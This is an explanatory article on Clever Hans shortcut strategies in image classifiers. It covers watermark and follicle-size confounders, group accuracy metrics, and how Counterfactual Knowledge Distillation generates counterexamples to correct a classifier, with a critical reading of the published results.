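# Generating counterexamples to mitigate Clever Hans strategies in image classifiers

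## Clever Hans strategies and counterfactual images

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into classes, such as horse and car, or healthy tissue and tumour. Its developers train it on labelled examples and then measure how many unseen images it sorts correctly. A good score doesn't show which part of the picture produced the answer. A classifier can score well by using a feature that accompanies the right class in the available images but doesn't define it, which researchers call a Clever Hans strategy. Such a feature is called a confounder, or spurious feature, and could be a watermark or the colour that one hospital's stain gives to tissue. The causal feature is the one that defines the class for the task, such as the mouth in a classifier of smiles.

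A Clever Hans strategy fails on images in which the confounder is missing or appears with a different class. One remedy is to generate counterexamples, which are artificial images that contradict the strategy and are labelled with their correct class. A person can see from them what the classifier relies on, and further training on them can change it. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use counterexamples for both purposes in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, with a procedure from 2023 called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD).

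### Two horses

Clever Hans was a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited around Germany in the early 1900s. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions, including whether the horse could see the questioner and whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Pfungst concluded that the horse was responding to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face as the taps approached the right number. Hans could therefore answer reliably without doing arithmetic, but only with a cue that every ordinary exhibition happened to supply. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name from animal psychology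 to machine learning, where it means much the same as "shortcut".

The best-known case in image classification also concerns horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 object classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses the local patterns of an image into one long list of numbers and applies a linear rule to it. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on a larger collection of images. On the class "horse", the Fisher vector classifier reached 80.45% average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks the images of a class above all the rest), and the neural network reached 81.60%.

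The team then computed heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its contribution to the classifier's output. For the deep network, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, the strongest region in some photographs was the lower left corner, which held a small copyright watermark. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one, and it had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

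Editing the images showed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the watermark. When the researchers removed the watermark from a horse photograph, this classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. They also pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse".

The watermark cannot explain the whole score, since four fifths of the horse photographs lack it. By grouping similar heatmaps, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the classifier also responded to horse and rider together, and to hurdles and other scenery of riding events. So a classifier can mix sound and unsound strategies and use different ones for different images. The problem also affected the newer deep network, which recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue strips that preprocessing had added at the edges of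 the picture. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, trained a deep anomaly detector with horses as the anomalies, and its heatmaps also highlighted the watermark, along with bars and fences.

### Why training produces such strategies and validation misses them

Training adjusts a classifier to lower its average error on the training images. Both the causal feature and the confounder help with that, and the objective does not distinguish between them. As Liznerski and colleagues point out, training gives the model no information that a feature that separates the classes well in the training images will be unwanted in use. If the confounder matches the class in 98 of 100 images, a rule that uses only the confounder misclassifies two, and also learning the causal feature can correct at most those two.

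The confounder is often also easier to learn than the causal feature. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe this as simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to prefer simple features and ignore more complex ones when several predict the class. In photographs, the simple feature may be a background texture, a colour cast or a watermark, while the causal feature may be the shape of an animal in any pose.

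A large network can memorise the few images that contradict the confounder one by one, so these images may not correct its reliance on the confounder. Delzer and Bender, who also worked on CFKD, trained classifiers on datasets, most of which had only eight training images for each combination of class and confounder that broke the usual pattern. Most of these classifiers got all the exceptions right in training but did badly on new images of the same kind.

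Ordinary validation does not catch this. Developers measure accuracy on data kept out of training, but those images usually come from the same collection and carry the same correlation. The watermark appeared on horse photographs in both the training and test sets of PASCAL VOC, so relying on it raised the test score. In medicine the same oversight could be dangerous. Delzer and Bender recall a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays, which correlated with how common the disease was at each hospital. Testing it on more X-rays from the same hospitals, in the same proportions, would have confirmed its accuracy.

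### Accuracy by group

The average over all images hides the failure, so the natural step is to split the images into groups. Each group consists of all images that share a class and a value of the confounder, so two classes and two values make four groups. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 photographs of faces, half of them smiling, each with a faint or bold watermark in the corner. The watermark is bold on 98% of the smiling faces and 2% of the others. A classifier that uses only the watermark and predicts "smiling" whenever it is bold performs as follows.

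| Group | Images | Classifier's output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not smiling, faint watermark | 490 | not smiling | 100% |
| Not smiling, bold watermark | 10 | smiling | 0% |
| Smiling, faint watermark | 10 | not smiling | 0% |
| Smiling, bold watermark | 490 | smiling | 100% |

The two groups of ten images that break the usual pairing of class and confounder are the minority groups. The classifier is right on 980 of the 1,000 images, an overall accuracy of 98%. Overall accuracy weights each group by its size, so the minority groups together have a weight of 2%.

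Average group accuracy (AGA) gives every group the same weight. Worst group accuracy (WGA) is the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst. With $\mathrm{Acc}_1$ to $\mathrm{Acc}_4$ for the accuracies in the four groups,

$$\mathrm{AGA}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_1+\mathrm{Acc}_2+\mathrm{Acc}_3+\mathrm{Acc}_4}{4}=\frac{100+0+0+100}{4}=50\%$$

$$\mathrm{WGA}=\min\{\mathrm{Acc}_1,\mathrm{Acc}_2,\mathrm{Acc}_3,\mathrm{Acc}_4\}=\min\{100,0,0,100\}=0\%$$

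Tossing a coin would also achieve an AGA of 50%. A second classifier that relies on the mouth and misclassifies 5% of the images in every group would score 95% on all three measures. A developer who chose between the two by ordinary validation accuracy would pick the one that relies on the watermark.

Two classifiers can have the same average group accuracy (AGA) but different worst group accuracies (WGA). A classifier that is 75% accurate on each of four groups has an AGA and a WGA of 75%. One that is always right on three groups and always wrong on the fourth also has an AGA of 75%, but its WGA is 0%.

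The example is hardly exaggerated. Delzer and Bender trained a network on synthetic images in the same proportions, with the brightness of a small square as the causal feature and the brightness of the background as the confounder. On the 200 validation images, the network reached 97.5% accuracy, with an AGA of 49.7% and a WGA of 0%, so it must have misclassified all four minority images and one majority image. On a test set with equal groups, its accuracy was 51.1%.

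On the other datasets, with the same proportions, WGA on the test images was 1.8% when the confounder was background brightness, 7.3% when it was the opacity of a watermark, and 38.2% when it was a person's gender, which a classifier has to infer from many facial details. Simplicity bias predicts this order, but the comparison is not a clean test because the causal features also differed between the datasets, and some may have been easier to learn.

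Researchers who construct such datasets set the strength of the link between class and confounder with a correlation parameter, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (no images in the minority groups). In the face example, the ordinary correlation coefficient between smile and watermark is 0.96. Bender and colleagues used a correlation parameter of 0.96 for four of the five datasets in their main comparison.

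Computing AGA or WGA requires group labels, which record the group each image belongs to. Annotators can only write these labels if they already know what the confounder is, and in the PASCAL VOC case nobody did. Also, if a minority group has only two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is a poor basis for choosing between classifiers.

### Counterfactual images

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the watermark's role by changing it and observing the classifier's output, but they needed a heatmap to learn what to change. Here, an explainer is an algorithm that finds such a change for a given classifier. It produces a counterfactual, which is a realistic, slightly altered version of an image that the classifier assigns to a different class than the original.

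In symbols, let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image that it assigns to class $y$, and $y'$ a different class. A counterfactual $\tilde{x}$ is an approximate solution of

$$\min_{\tilde{x}}\; d(x,\tilde{x})\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\tilde{x})=y'\ \text{ and }\ \tilde{x}\in\mathcal{M},$$

where $d$ measures the size of the change and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of realistic images of the kind in question, which the literature calls the data manifold. The change has to be small because otherwise any photograph of a smiling stranger would count as a counterfactual for an unsmiling face, and the comparison would single out nothing. The condition on $f$ ties the image to one particular classifier, so that two classifiers with different strategies will in general yield different counterfactuals for the same photograph. Delzer and Bender add that a person must be able to see and understand the change,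 which limits how small it should be.

Without the requirement of realism, the search tends to end in an adversarial example, an image with a minimal perturbation that also changes the classifier's output. The perturbation is often barely visible and similar to random noise. It exposes a weakness in the classifier, but a person comparing the image with the original sees two faces that look identical and can't tell whether the classifier uses mouths or watermarks. Delzer and Bender note that small local errors of this sort can also occur among realistic images, so requiring realism does not fully remove the difficulty.

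A generative model trained on many images of a given kind helps keep the altered images realistic. The explainer passes its alterations through this model, which makes changes such as a wider mouth or a darker watermark more likely than scattered noise.

### True and false counterfactuals

Suppose a classifier correctly assigns a faintly watermarked photograph of an unsmiling woman to "not smiling", and an explainer searches for a version that the classifier assigns to "smiling". The explainer may return an image in which the woman smiles. This is a true counterfactual, because the causal feature changed and the new class is correct. It may instead return an image in which the watermark is bold but her mouth is unchanged. This is a false counterfactual, because the classifier now assigns an unsmiling woman to "smiling".

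In a false counterfactual, the new class is false, but the image may still accurately explain the classifier's decision, because it shows that a bolder watermark was enough to change the prediction. A single false counterfactual is only a hint of a Clever Hans strategy, since a classifier can use the mouth in one photograph and the watermark in the next. If many photographs yield the same kind of change, they provide strong evidence of such a strategy, without anyone having to name the confounder beforehand.

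A false counterfactual can also be used for training. With its original label, "not smiling", the woman with the bold watermark is a counterexample because the image contradicts the rule that bold watermarks mean smiles. It also belongs to a minority group, which had ten members in the example above. If each of the 490 unsmiling faces with a faint watermark yielded one such image, that group would grow from 10 to 500. Doing the same with the smiling faces would fill the other minority group, and the watermark-only rule would then be right on just under half the images (980 of 1,980). This is an upper limit for one pass, since real explainers do not succeed on every image. The new images are also more varied than repeated copies of the original ten would be, because each takes its face, lighting and pose from a different photograph. Bender and colleagues argue that this makes the minority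 groups as varied as the majority groups.

True counterfactuals are less useful for this purpose. If a classifier depends entirely on the watermark, changing only the mouth cannot alter its output, so any true counterfactual must also change the watermark. It turns an unsmiling face with a faint watermark into a smiling face with a bold one, which adds another image to a group that is already large. Delzer and Bender say that CFKD discards true counterfactuals and keeps the false ones because of this tendency.

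The classifier cannot sort the images into true and false, because both kinds are constructed so that it assigns them to the new class. In CFKD, a teacher sorts them instead. The teacher may be a person who knows the subject or a second program with better information.

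## Ovarian follicles: a size shortcut that heatmaps did not show

CFKD grew out of a toxicology project. The chemical company BASF and the Technische Universität Berlin wanted a program that could count egg follicles in microscope images of rat ovaries, and a classifier they trained during the project relied on follicle size. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) describe how they discovered this and first tried to correct it. Heatmaps had revealed the watermark on the horse photographs, but they did not reveal this confounder.

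### Counting follicles for toxicity tests

A follicle is a small, roundish structure in the ovary that holds an immature egg cell. To find out whether a chemical harms the development of egg cells, toxicologists give it to rats, count the follicles in the ovaries of their female offspring, and compare the result with the offspring of untreated rats. Under OECD guidelines 443 and 416 for chemical testing, they must count primordial follicles, which are at the earliest stage, and growing follicles. Highly trained staff count them by hand on slices of tissue, which is slow.

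The two stages differ in the granulosa cells around the egg cell, which form a single flat layer in a primordial follicle and two or more layers in a growing one. The number of layers is therefore the causal feature. Size is the confounder, because growing follicles are also larger on average.

Follicles get larger as they develop, whereas a watermark is an accident of how someone collected the images. A rule based on size would therefore work fairly well on most rat ovaries, but it could still spoil a toxicity test. If a chemical made primordial follicles swell without moving them to the next stage, a classifier that relied on size would count some of them as growing, and the toxicologists would see a shift between stages that had not happened.

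Regulation was another reason to look beyond accuracy. Laboratories work under quality rules called Good Laboratory Practice, and Bender and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that a system can be validated under these rules only if its decision-making is as transparent as possible.

### From heatmaps to counterfactuals

The Berlin researchers' industry partner supplied them with 1,600 rat follicles and a trained Yolo model, a neural network that locates and classifies objects in an image. The model was highly accurate on test images. To see how it reached its answers, the team adapted layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to it. LRP produces heatmaps by tracing a network's output back to the pixels.

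LRP treats the output as a quantity called relevance and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron distributes its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in the later layer, and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ in the earlier layer to the input of neuron $j$. If a neuron has relevance 6 and two earlier neurons contributed 2 and 1 to its input, they receive 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the heatmap divides the whole output among the pixels, $f(x)=\sum_p R_p$.

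If the Yolo model had counted layers, we would expect the heatmaps to show relevance concentrated on the granulosa cells. Bender and colleagues did not find this pattern. They concluded that the model used some other strategy, but they could not tell from the heatmaps which one.

They then generated counterfactuals with an explainer built on a normalizing flow (a kind of generative model). To make the images easier to generate, they blacked out everything outside a circle fitted to each detected follicle, and they trained a classifier on these masked images. When the explainer had to turn a primordial follicle into a growing one, it enlarged the follicle but added no granulosa cells. This false counterfactual pointed to size as the confounder.

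### What a heatmap can leave out

A heatmap assigns a number to each pixel, but size is not a property of any one pixel. In a simplified image, every pixel inside the follicle could have the value 1 and every pixel outside it the value 0, with a classifier that adds up the pixels and outputs "growing" if the total exceeds 250. LRP would give every pixel in the follicle a relevance of 1, so a follicle of 100 pixels and one of 400 pixels would both appear as evenly coloured discs. The relevances add up to the classifier's total, as LRP is designed to ensure, and that total is the follicle's area. But a person looking at the disc learns only that the classifier used the follicle, which a sound classifier would also do.

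Bender and colleagues list position and colour profile alongside size as features that raise the same difficulty. They add that attribution methods (the family to which LRP belongs) cannot highlight the absence of a feature. This applies directly to follicles, because a primordial follicle is distinguished by its lack of a second layer of granulosa cells.

The 2023 experiments on photographs of faces included two more kinds of confounder that heatmaps can't fully reveal. One was a slight shift in colour or brightness across the whole picture. A heatmap for a classifier that relies on such a shift marks the whole image, and a human expert can't see the confounder in it. The other was the opacity of a copyright tag. A heatmap can highlight the corner containing the tag without showing whether the classifier responded to the tag's presence or to how faint it was.

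A counterfactual avoids this problem because it shows the feature with a different value. An expert who compares a follicle before and after the change can see that it has grown, instead of inferring this from the location of coloured pixels.

### The case for heatmaps

The heatmaps and counterfactuals explained different models, so their results are not directly comparable. The heatmaps explained the Yolo model, which had to find follicles in a slice of tissue as well as classify them. The counterfactuals explained a classifier trained on masked images of single follicles. They showed only that this second classifier relied on size, and the Yolo model may have used another strategy. The mask may also have encouraged the shortcut. If all the images had the same scale, smaller follicles would have wider black borders, which is a very easy feature to learn.

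A defender of heatmaps can also argue that they should be read together rather than one at a time. Delzer and Bender computed heatmaps for all the training and validation images of a follicle classifier and used SpRAy to group similar ones. The clusters roughly followed follicle size. Of the images that the clustering marked as large growing follicles, 96.5% were large, and of those marked as small growing follicles, 63.4% were small. The group sizes in this comparison don't match those given for the dataset, so the percentages are best taken as approximate. Together, the heatmaps therefore contained information about size, even if a person could not see it in a single one.

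This is a good reply, but Delzer and Bender already knew that size was the confounder. They tried many settings, inspected the resulting plots, and drew the cluster boundaries by hand, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the confounder could reproduce such results. They also could not rule out that the follicle clusters reflected some other spurious correlation. Clustering heatmaps therefore seems better for checking a suspected size confounder than for discovering one.

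Counterfactuals are also not always easy to read. Bender and colleagues concede that for one of the faces with a brightness shift, it is "not that obvious" what the explainer changed, even though they had added the confounder themselves.

This case shows that an expert can study heatmaps of an accurate model and fail to learn its strategy, and that a counterfactual can reveal reliance on size. One case can't establish how often either happens. Measuring that would require many classifiers with known confounders, and people who try to identify the confounders with each method without being told what they are. The 2023 paper draws the suitably modest conclusion that attribution methods may detect only a subset of confounders and that counterfactuals are needed as a complement.

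### How far size predicts the stage

In 2025, Bender and colleagues released a follicle dataset of 1,507 images, with masks that mark the causal and spurious features. The images fall into four groups.

| Stage | Small | Large | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primordial | 776 | 155 | 931 |
| Growing | 117 | 459 | 576 |

A classifier that used only size would classify 776 + 459 = 1,235 images correctly (82.0%), with an AGA of 50% and a WGA of 0%. The ordinary correlation coefficient between size and stage is about 0.62, well below the 0.96 for the watermarked faces. The two minority groups contain 272 images, or 18% of the total, so a classifier has far more opportunity to learn from exceptions here than in most of the constructed datasets.

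It nevertheless learned to depend considerably on size. The uncorrected classifier of Delzer and Bender scored 84.5% on the test images overall, barely more than the size rule would achieve on the full dataset. Its average group accuracy (AGA) was 72.5% and its worst group accuracy (WGA) was 48.1%. A classifier that used only size would have a WGA of zero, so this one must have used other features too. But its AGA was 12 points below its overall accuracy, so it must have done worse on some of the groups with fewer images. This fits the diagnosis from the counterfactuals, and it is based on counting errors instead of interpreting images.

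### After the correction

In the first attempt at correction, in 2023, the researchers acted as the teacher and ran three rounds of CFKD with 100 counterfactuals each. They had no follicle data free of the correlation between size and stage, so they reported no accuracies and looked at new counterfactuals instead. Before the correction, the explainer changed the follicle's size. Afterwards, it tried to remove granulosa cells when turning a growing follicle into a primordial one.

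The 2025 paper contains a similar pair of images, made with a newer explainer. The counterfactual for the original classifier changes the follicle's size, and the one for the corrected classifier changes the inner granulosa cells. This is the desired change, but a few published examples cannot show how consistently the corrected classifier relies on these cells.

Accuracy by group is a better check. The table gives the follicle results, in per cent, from the 2025 paper and the 2026 study by Delzer and Bender. Of the four competing methods, Group DRO and DFR give small groups more weight in training, while P-ClArC and RR-ClArC make the network less sensitive to the confounder. All four require group labels, and the last column shows their results when those labels came from clusters of heatmaps instead of the true sizes.

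| Method | AGA, 2025 | AGA, 2026 | WGA, 2026 | AGA, 2026, labels from heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 65.9 | 72.5 | 48.1 | 72.5 |
| Group DRO | 79.2 | 79.2 | 66.7 | 73.5 |
| DFR | 73.3 | 82.7 | 70.8 | 76.1 |
| P-ClArC | 76.6 | 76.6 | 66.7 | 78.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 79.8 | 79.8 | 66.7 | 68.8 |
| CFKD | 83.9 | 83.9 | 66.7 | 83.9 (uses no group labels) |

CFKD has the highest AGA in both papers. Its gain is 18.0 points in the first and 11.4 in the second, only because the baselines differ. The corrected values for CFKD and three other methods are identical to one decimal place, which suggests that both papers report the same runs, so the 2026 figure is probably not an independent replication. DFR's AGA does change, from 73.3% in the first paper to 82.7% in the second, which reduces CFKD's lead over it from 10.6 points to 1.2.

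A lead of 1.2 points means very little on a dataset of this size. Delzer and Bender set aside 10% of the images for testing. The smallest group, small growing follicles, has 117 images, and

$$0.10\times 117=11.7\approx 12.$$

This group has 12 test images, so each one changes the group's accuracy by 8.3 points and AGA by 2.1 points. If DFR had classified one more of them correctly, it would have been ahead of CFKD.

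The WGA is even less informative. CFKD raised it from 48.1% to 66.7%, but Group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC reached the same value, and DFR did better. On 12 images, 66.7% would be eight correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 39% to 86%. So few images allow only a few possible scores, which makes ties likely.

No count of correct answers out of 12 gives the reported 48.1% or 70.8%. Unless these figures are averages over several runs, the first requires at least 27 images (13 correct) and the second at least 24 (17 correct). The test set may therefore have been larger than the stated split implies. Even with 24 images, the interval around 66.7% would run from about 47% to 82%.

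Small choices in the set-up also matter. Delzer and Bender report that P-ClArC would have reached an AGA of 81.1% instead of 76.6% if they had changed only how they computed the direction of the confounder. This 4.5-point difference is larger than CFKD's lead over RR-ClArC.

The results support CFKD more clearly when group labels are missing. With labels derived from heatmaps, the best competing method reached an AGA of 78.3%, and RR-ClArC fell below the uncorrected classifier. In the 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues also augmented the data with a diffusion model that made changes without regard to the classifier's weaknesses. The AGA stayed at 65.9%, so adding more generated images doesn't by itself explain CFKD's gain.

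But CFKD also uses outside information, which comes from the teacher. In the 2026 study, the teacher was generally a second network trained on a version of the data with groups of equal size. Only 117 small growing follicles were available, so a balanced version of the follicle dataset could hold at most 468 images unless the researchers had others.

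## Synthetic squares: the correction loop step by step

With so few small growing follicles, it is hard to train a good teacher for that task or measure a corrected classifier precisely. Computer-generated images avoid both problems because a program can draw as many images of each group as researchers need. In the Squares dataset, the causal feature and the confounder are also single numbers, so researchers can follow CFKD step by step and see what it does to the classifier.

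### Four numbers per image

The dataset comes from *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), in which Bender, Herrmann and colleagues present the explainer that CFKD now uses. Each 64-by-64-pixel image shows a small red square on a plain background. Apart from mild random noise, four numbers determine the image: the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. Both brightness values run from 0 to 1. An image is labeled "dark square" if the square's brightness is below 0.5 and "bright square" otherwise.

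The background's brightness is the confounder. It covers many more pixels than the square does, and Bender and colleagues give this as one reason why a classifier comes to rely on it. In the version that Delzer and Bender call symmetric, the 800 training images include 392 dark squares on bright backgrounds and 392 bright squares on dark ones. Only eight images show a dark square on a dark background, and another eight show a bright square on a bright background. (Delzer and Bender pair the groups this way when they introduce the dataset and the other way round when they discuss the uncorrected classifiers. The arithmetic is the same for both.)

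The classifier being corrected, called the student, is a ResNet-18, a standard image network of moderate size. It is the network whose accuracy on these images fell from 97.5% in validation to 51.1% on equal groups.

### One round of CFKD

CFKD starts with a trained student, an explainer, a teacher, and a set of labeled images. The steps below follow one training image, which has a square of brightness 0.2 on a background of brightness 0.8 and is therefore labeled "dark square".

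1. It chooses a target class other than the image's own. Here the only possibility is "bright square".
2. The explainer alters the image until the student assigns it to the target class. This student relies on the background, so darkening the background to 0.2 may be enough, with the square left at 0.2.
3. The teacher judges whether the class really changed. The square is still dark, so this is a false counterfactual.
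4. CFKD gives the new image its original label, "dark square", although the student calls it "bright square".
5. The new image joins the training data.
6. Once every image has gone through these steps, the student trains again on the enlarged dataset.
7. The next round starts with the retrained student, whose counterfactuals may reveal a different weakness.

After each round, CFKD measures feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals from validation images that the teacher accepts as true. At the end, it keeps the student with the best feedback accuracy. Delzer and Bender ran only one round. They say that one is usually enough for a clear improvement and that further rounds help less and less.

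The name CFKD refers to knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. In CFKD, the student learns from the teacher's judgements on images that the explainer made specifically for that student. Each image has one possible target class when there are two classes, but it would have nine if there were ten. Delzer and Bender warn that generating counterfactuals for every target class could quickly become infeasible.

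### Why the search goes past the boundary

In 2023, Bender and colleagues continued the search for each counterexample until the student's confidence in the target class reached 0.8. A search for the smallest possible change would stop at the decision boundary, where the student is equally confident in both classes, but they explain that adding images there hardly moves the boundary.

Suppose the student's rule is "a background below 0.5 means a bright square". A minimal counterfactual might have a dark square and a background of 0.49. The student could classify this image correctly by lowering its threshold to 0.48, while still ignoring the square. A dark square on a background of 0.2 is harder to accommodate, because many of the 392 bright squares on dark backgrounds have backgrounds about as dark.

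The usual training objective also gives more weight to an image on the far side. Let $p$ be the student's confidence in the target class and $z$ the score from which it computes that confidence, so that $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If CFKD restores the original label, the loss on the image and its slope are

$$L=-\ln(1-p),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=p.$$

At $p=0.5$ the loss is 0.69 and the slope is 0.5. At $p=0.8$ the loss is 1.61 and the slope is 0.8, so the image pushes the student's score back 60% harder.

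The target confidence can also be too high. A higher target moves the result further from the original image, and at some point there is no reason to think that the other features have stayed the same. Bender and colleagues describe a trade-off between staying close to the original and obtaining informative false counterfactuals, and they chose 0.8 by trial. Delzer and Bender don't state a target confidence for their 2026 experiments, but they closely followed the settings of the earlier implementation.

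### Whether to keep the true counterfactuals

The published versions of CFKD differ in how they handle counterfactuals that the teacher judges to be true. The 2023 algorithm by Bender and colleagues adds them to the training data with the target class as their label, so it uses every counterfactual. The pseudocode in the 2025 paper adds only the false ones. The accompanying text describes adding both, but a later passage on the oracle teacher discards the true ones. In 2026, Delzer and Bender discarded true counterfactuals because they tend to enlarge the majority groups.

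CFKD could weaken the shortcut more by adding only false counterfactuals than by adding true ones as well. Suppose half the images in every group yield a false counterfactual, in which only the background changes, and the other half yield a true one, in which the square changes too. Adding only the false ones increases each majority group from 392 to 396 images and each minority group from 8 to 204, which reduces the correlation between square and background from 0.96 to 0.32. If CFKD also adds the true ones, each majority group has 592 images and each minority group has 208, and the correlation falls only to 0.48.

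But this argument assumes that the student relies on the background. After a successful correction, the student relies on the square instead, so a true counterfactual may change only the square. A dark square on a bright background then becomes a bright square on a bright background, which belongs to a minority group. True counterfactuals could therefore help balance the data in later rounds, where the 2023 version might be the better choice. The 2026 study ran only one round, so this doesn't affect it.

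### Counting the groups

Rebalancing works best when every training image yields exactly one false counterfactual, with the background flipped from bright to dark or from dark to bright. The table compares this case with one in which the explainer makes the same flip four times for every image. Both cases are idealised illustrations, not measured results.

| Group | Original images | After one flip per image | After four identical flips per image |
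|---|---|---|---|
| Dark square, bright background | 392 | 400 | 424 |
| Dark square, dark background | 8 | 400 | 1,576 |
| Bright square, bright background | 8 | 400 | 1,576 |
| Bright square, dark background | 392 | 400 | 424 |
| Correlation | 0.96 | 0 | −0.58 |

Flipping each image once adds as many new images to each group as its counterpart originally had. This balances the groups exactly, so the background no longer helps predict the class.

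Four identical flips overshoot. Dark squares would now appear mostly on dark backgrounds, and a student could score 78.8% on the enlarged dataset with the opposite shortcut. In general, if each majority group has $M$ images, each minority group has $m$, and every image yields $k$ flips, the correlation changes from $r$ to $r'$:

$$r=\frac{M-m}{M+m},\qquad r'=\frac{(M+km)-(m+kM)}{(M+km)+(m+kM)}=\frac{1-k}{1+k}\,r.$$

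The correlation disappears at $k=1$ and changes sign above it.

This matters in practice because Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each image. To prevent repetition, their explainer, SCE, locks the direction of change after making one counterfactual of an image, so the next has to differ from the original in some other way. On Squares, if the first counterfactual darkens the background, the second would have to change the square, and the teacher would judge it true. Few other changes are possible, since the square's position has no bearing on the class. In their own tests of SCE, Bender and colleagues found that an image typically allows only one or two distinct counterfactuals.

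If the lock worked perfectly, each image would therefore supply about one background flip, however many counterfactuals the researchers requested, and the groups would end up nearly balanced. Delzer and Bender don't report how many of the four the teacher judged false or how large the groups became, so we can't check how balanced the groups were.

The same formula applies when the correlation is 1 and the minority groups are empty. One flip per image would still bring the correlation to 0. Bender and colleagues report that CFKD remained effective on Squares in this setting, where two competing methods, DFR and RR-ClArC, cannot be applied. The generative model had been trained without any dark squares on dark backgrounds, but the explainer only had to darken the background around an existing square. Square brightness and background brightness both predicted the class perfectly, so only the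 teacher could supply the information about which one defined it.

### How the student changes

Because only two numbers matter in this dataset, Delzer and Bender could draw the student's decision boundary. They generated images for a grid of brightness values and plotted the student's output, with the square's brightness on the horizontal axis and the background's on the vertical. A perfect boundary would be a vertical line at 0.5. The uncorrected student's boundary was almost horizontal, so its answer depended almost entirely on the background. After CFKD, the boundary was close to the vertical line, and the region of low confidence was narrow.

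The counterfactuals changed accordingly. In the examples that Bender and colleagues show, the explainer altered the background before the correction and the square afterwards. This follows from the geometry. As an illustration, let $s$ and $b$ be the brightness of the square and the background, and let a simplified student answer "bright square" whenever

$$w_s\,(s-0.5)-w_b\,(b-0.5)>0.$$

The weights $w_s$ and $w_b$ express how much the student relies on each feature. The shortest path to the boundary changes $s$ and $b$ in proportion to these weights. With $w_s=0.1$ and $w_b=1$, an image with $s=0.2$ and $b=0.8$ reaches the boundary at about $s=0.23$ and $b=0.47$. The square is still dark, so any counterfactual just beyond this point is false. With the weights swapped, the same image reaches the boundary at about $s=0.53$ and $b=0.77$, and the counterfactual is true.

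Delzer and Bender measured the effect on 1,600 test images, 400 from each group.

| Version of Squares | AGA before | AGA after | WGA before | WGA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 12.0% | 78.0% |

In the symmetric version, the student's correct answers in its worst group rose from 7 out of 400 to 353 (88.3%). This is much firmer evidence than the follicle results, where a single image could shift the accuracy of the smallest group by several points. With 400 images, the 95% confidence interval extends only about three points either way. That interval doesn't cover variation between training runs, and Delzer and Bender trained one student for each version. The 2025 paper gives the same AGA of 94.5%, probably from the same run.

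The correction is also incomplete. An AGA of 94.5% means 88 errors among the 1,600 test images, 47 of them in one group. If the student had stopped using the background altogether, we would expect the errors to be spread more evenly.

The asymmetric version has only one minority group. Its 800 training images contain 200 dark squares on bright backgrounds, 200 dark squares on dark backgrounds, 392 bright squares on bright backgrounds and 8 bright squares on dark backgrounds. The background alone is a poor guide to the class, but a mixed rule that predicts "dark square" on dark backgrounds and otherwise uses the square's brightness is right on 792 of the 800 images. Its AGA would be 75%, since it fails on only one of the four groups, bright squares on dark backgrounds. This may be why the uncorrected student started from a higher AGA than in the symmetric version.

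For a student with this mixed rule, the false counterfactuals would all fall in the group that has only eight members. The student would classify a dark square on a bright background as a bright square only if the square itself changed, so that counterfactual is true. For a bright square on a bright background, darkening the background is enough to change the prediction, which produces a false counterfactual in the eight-member group. Augmentation that ignored the student would have spread its new images over all four groups. CFKD did well on this version too, although RR-ClArC reached a slightly higher AGA of 92.4%.

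### Retraining the network or only its last layer

"Retrain" can mean training a new network from scratch on the enlarged dataset, continuing to train all the layers of the old one, or adjusting only its last layer. Delzer and Bender mention training from scratch as an option, but they got their results by training only the last layer, for at most 20 passes through the data.

In a ResNet-18, the last layer combines 512 numbers computed by the earlier layers into one score per class. With two classes it has $512\times 2+2=1{,}026$ adjustable values, out of about 11 million in the whole network. Training only this layer is fast and leaves little room for memorising individual images. But it can only reweight what the earlier layers already extract, so it could not have recovered the square's brightness if they had discarded it completely.

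The jump from 51.1% to 94.5% therefore suggests that the uncorrected student's earlier layers must still have measured the square's brightness fairly well, even though its answers did not depend on the square. DFR also trains only the last layer, but with the same student it reached just 52.1%. Of the explanations Delzer and Bender suggest, the one that fits better is that DFR had only 32 images to train on, all from the original training set, and the student already classified them correctly, so it had almost nothing to learn from them. They also suggest that the last layer may be the wrong place to correct such simple features, but CFKD's success in correcting that layer is evidence against this.

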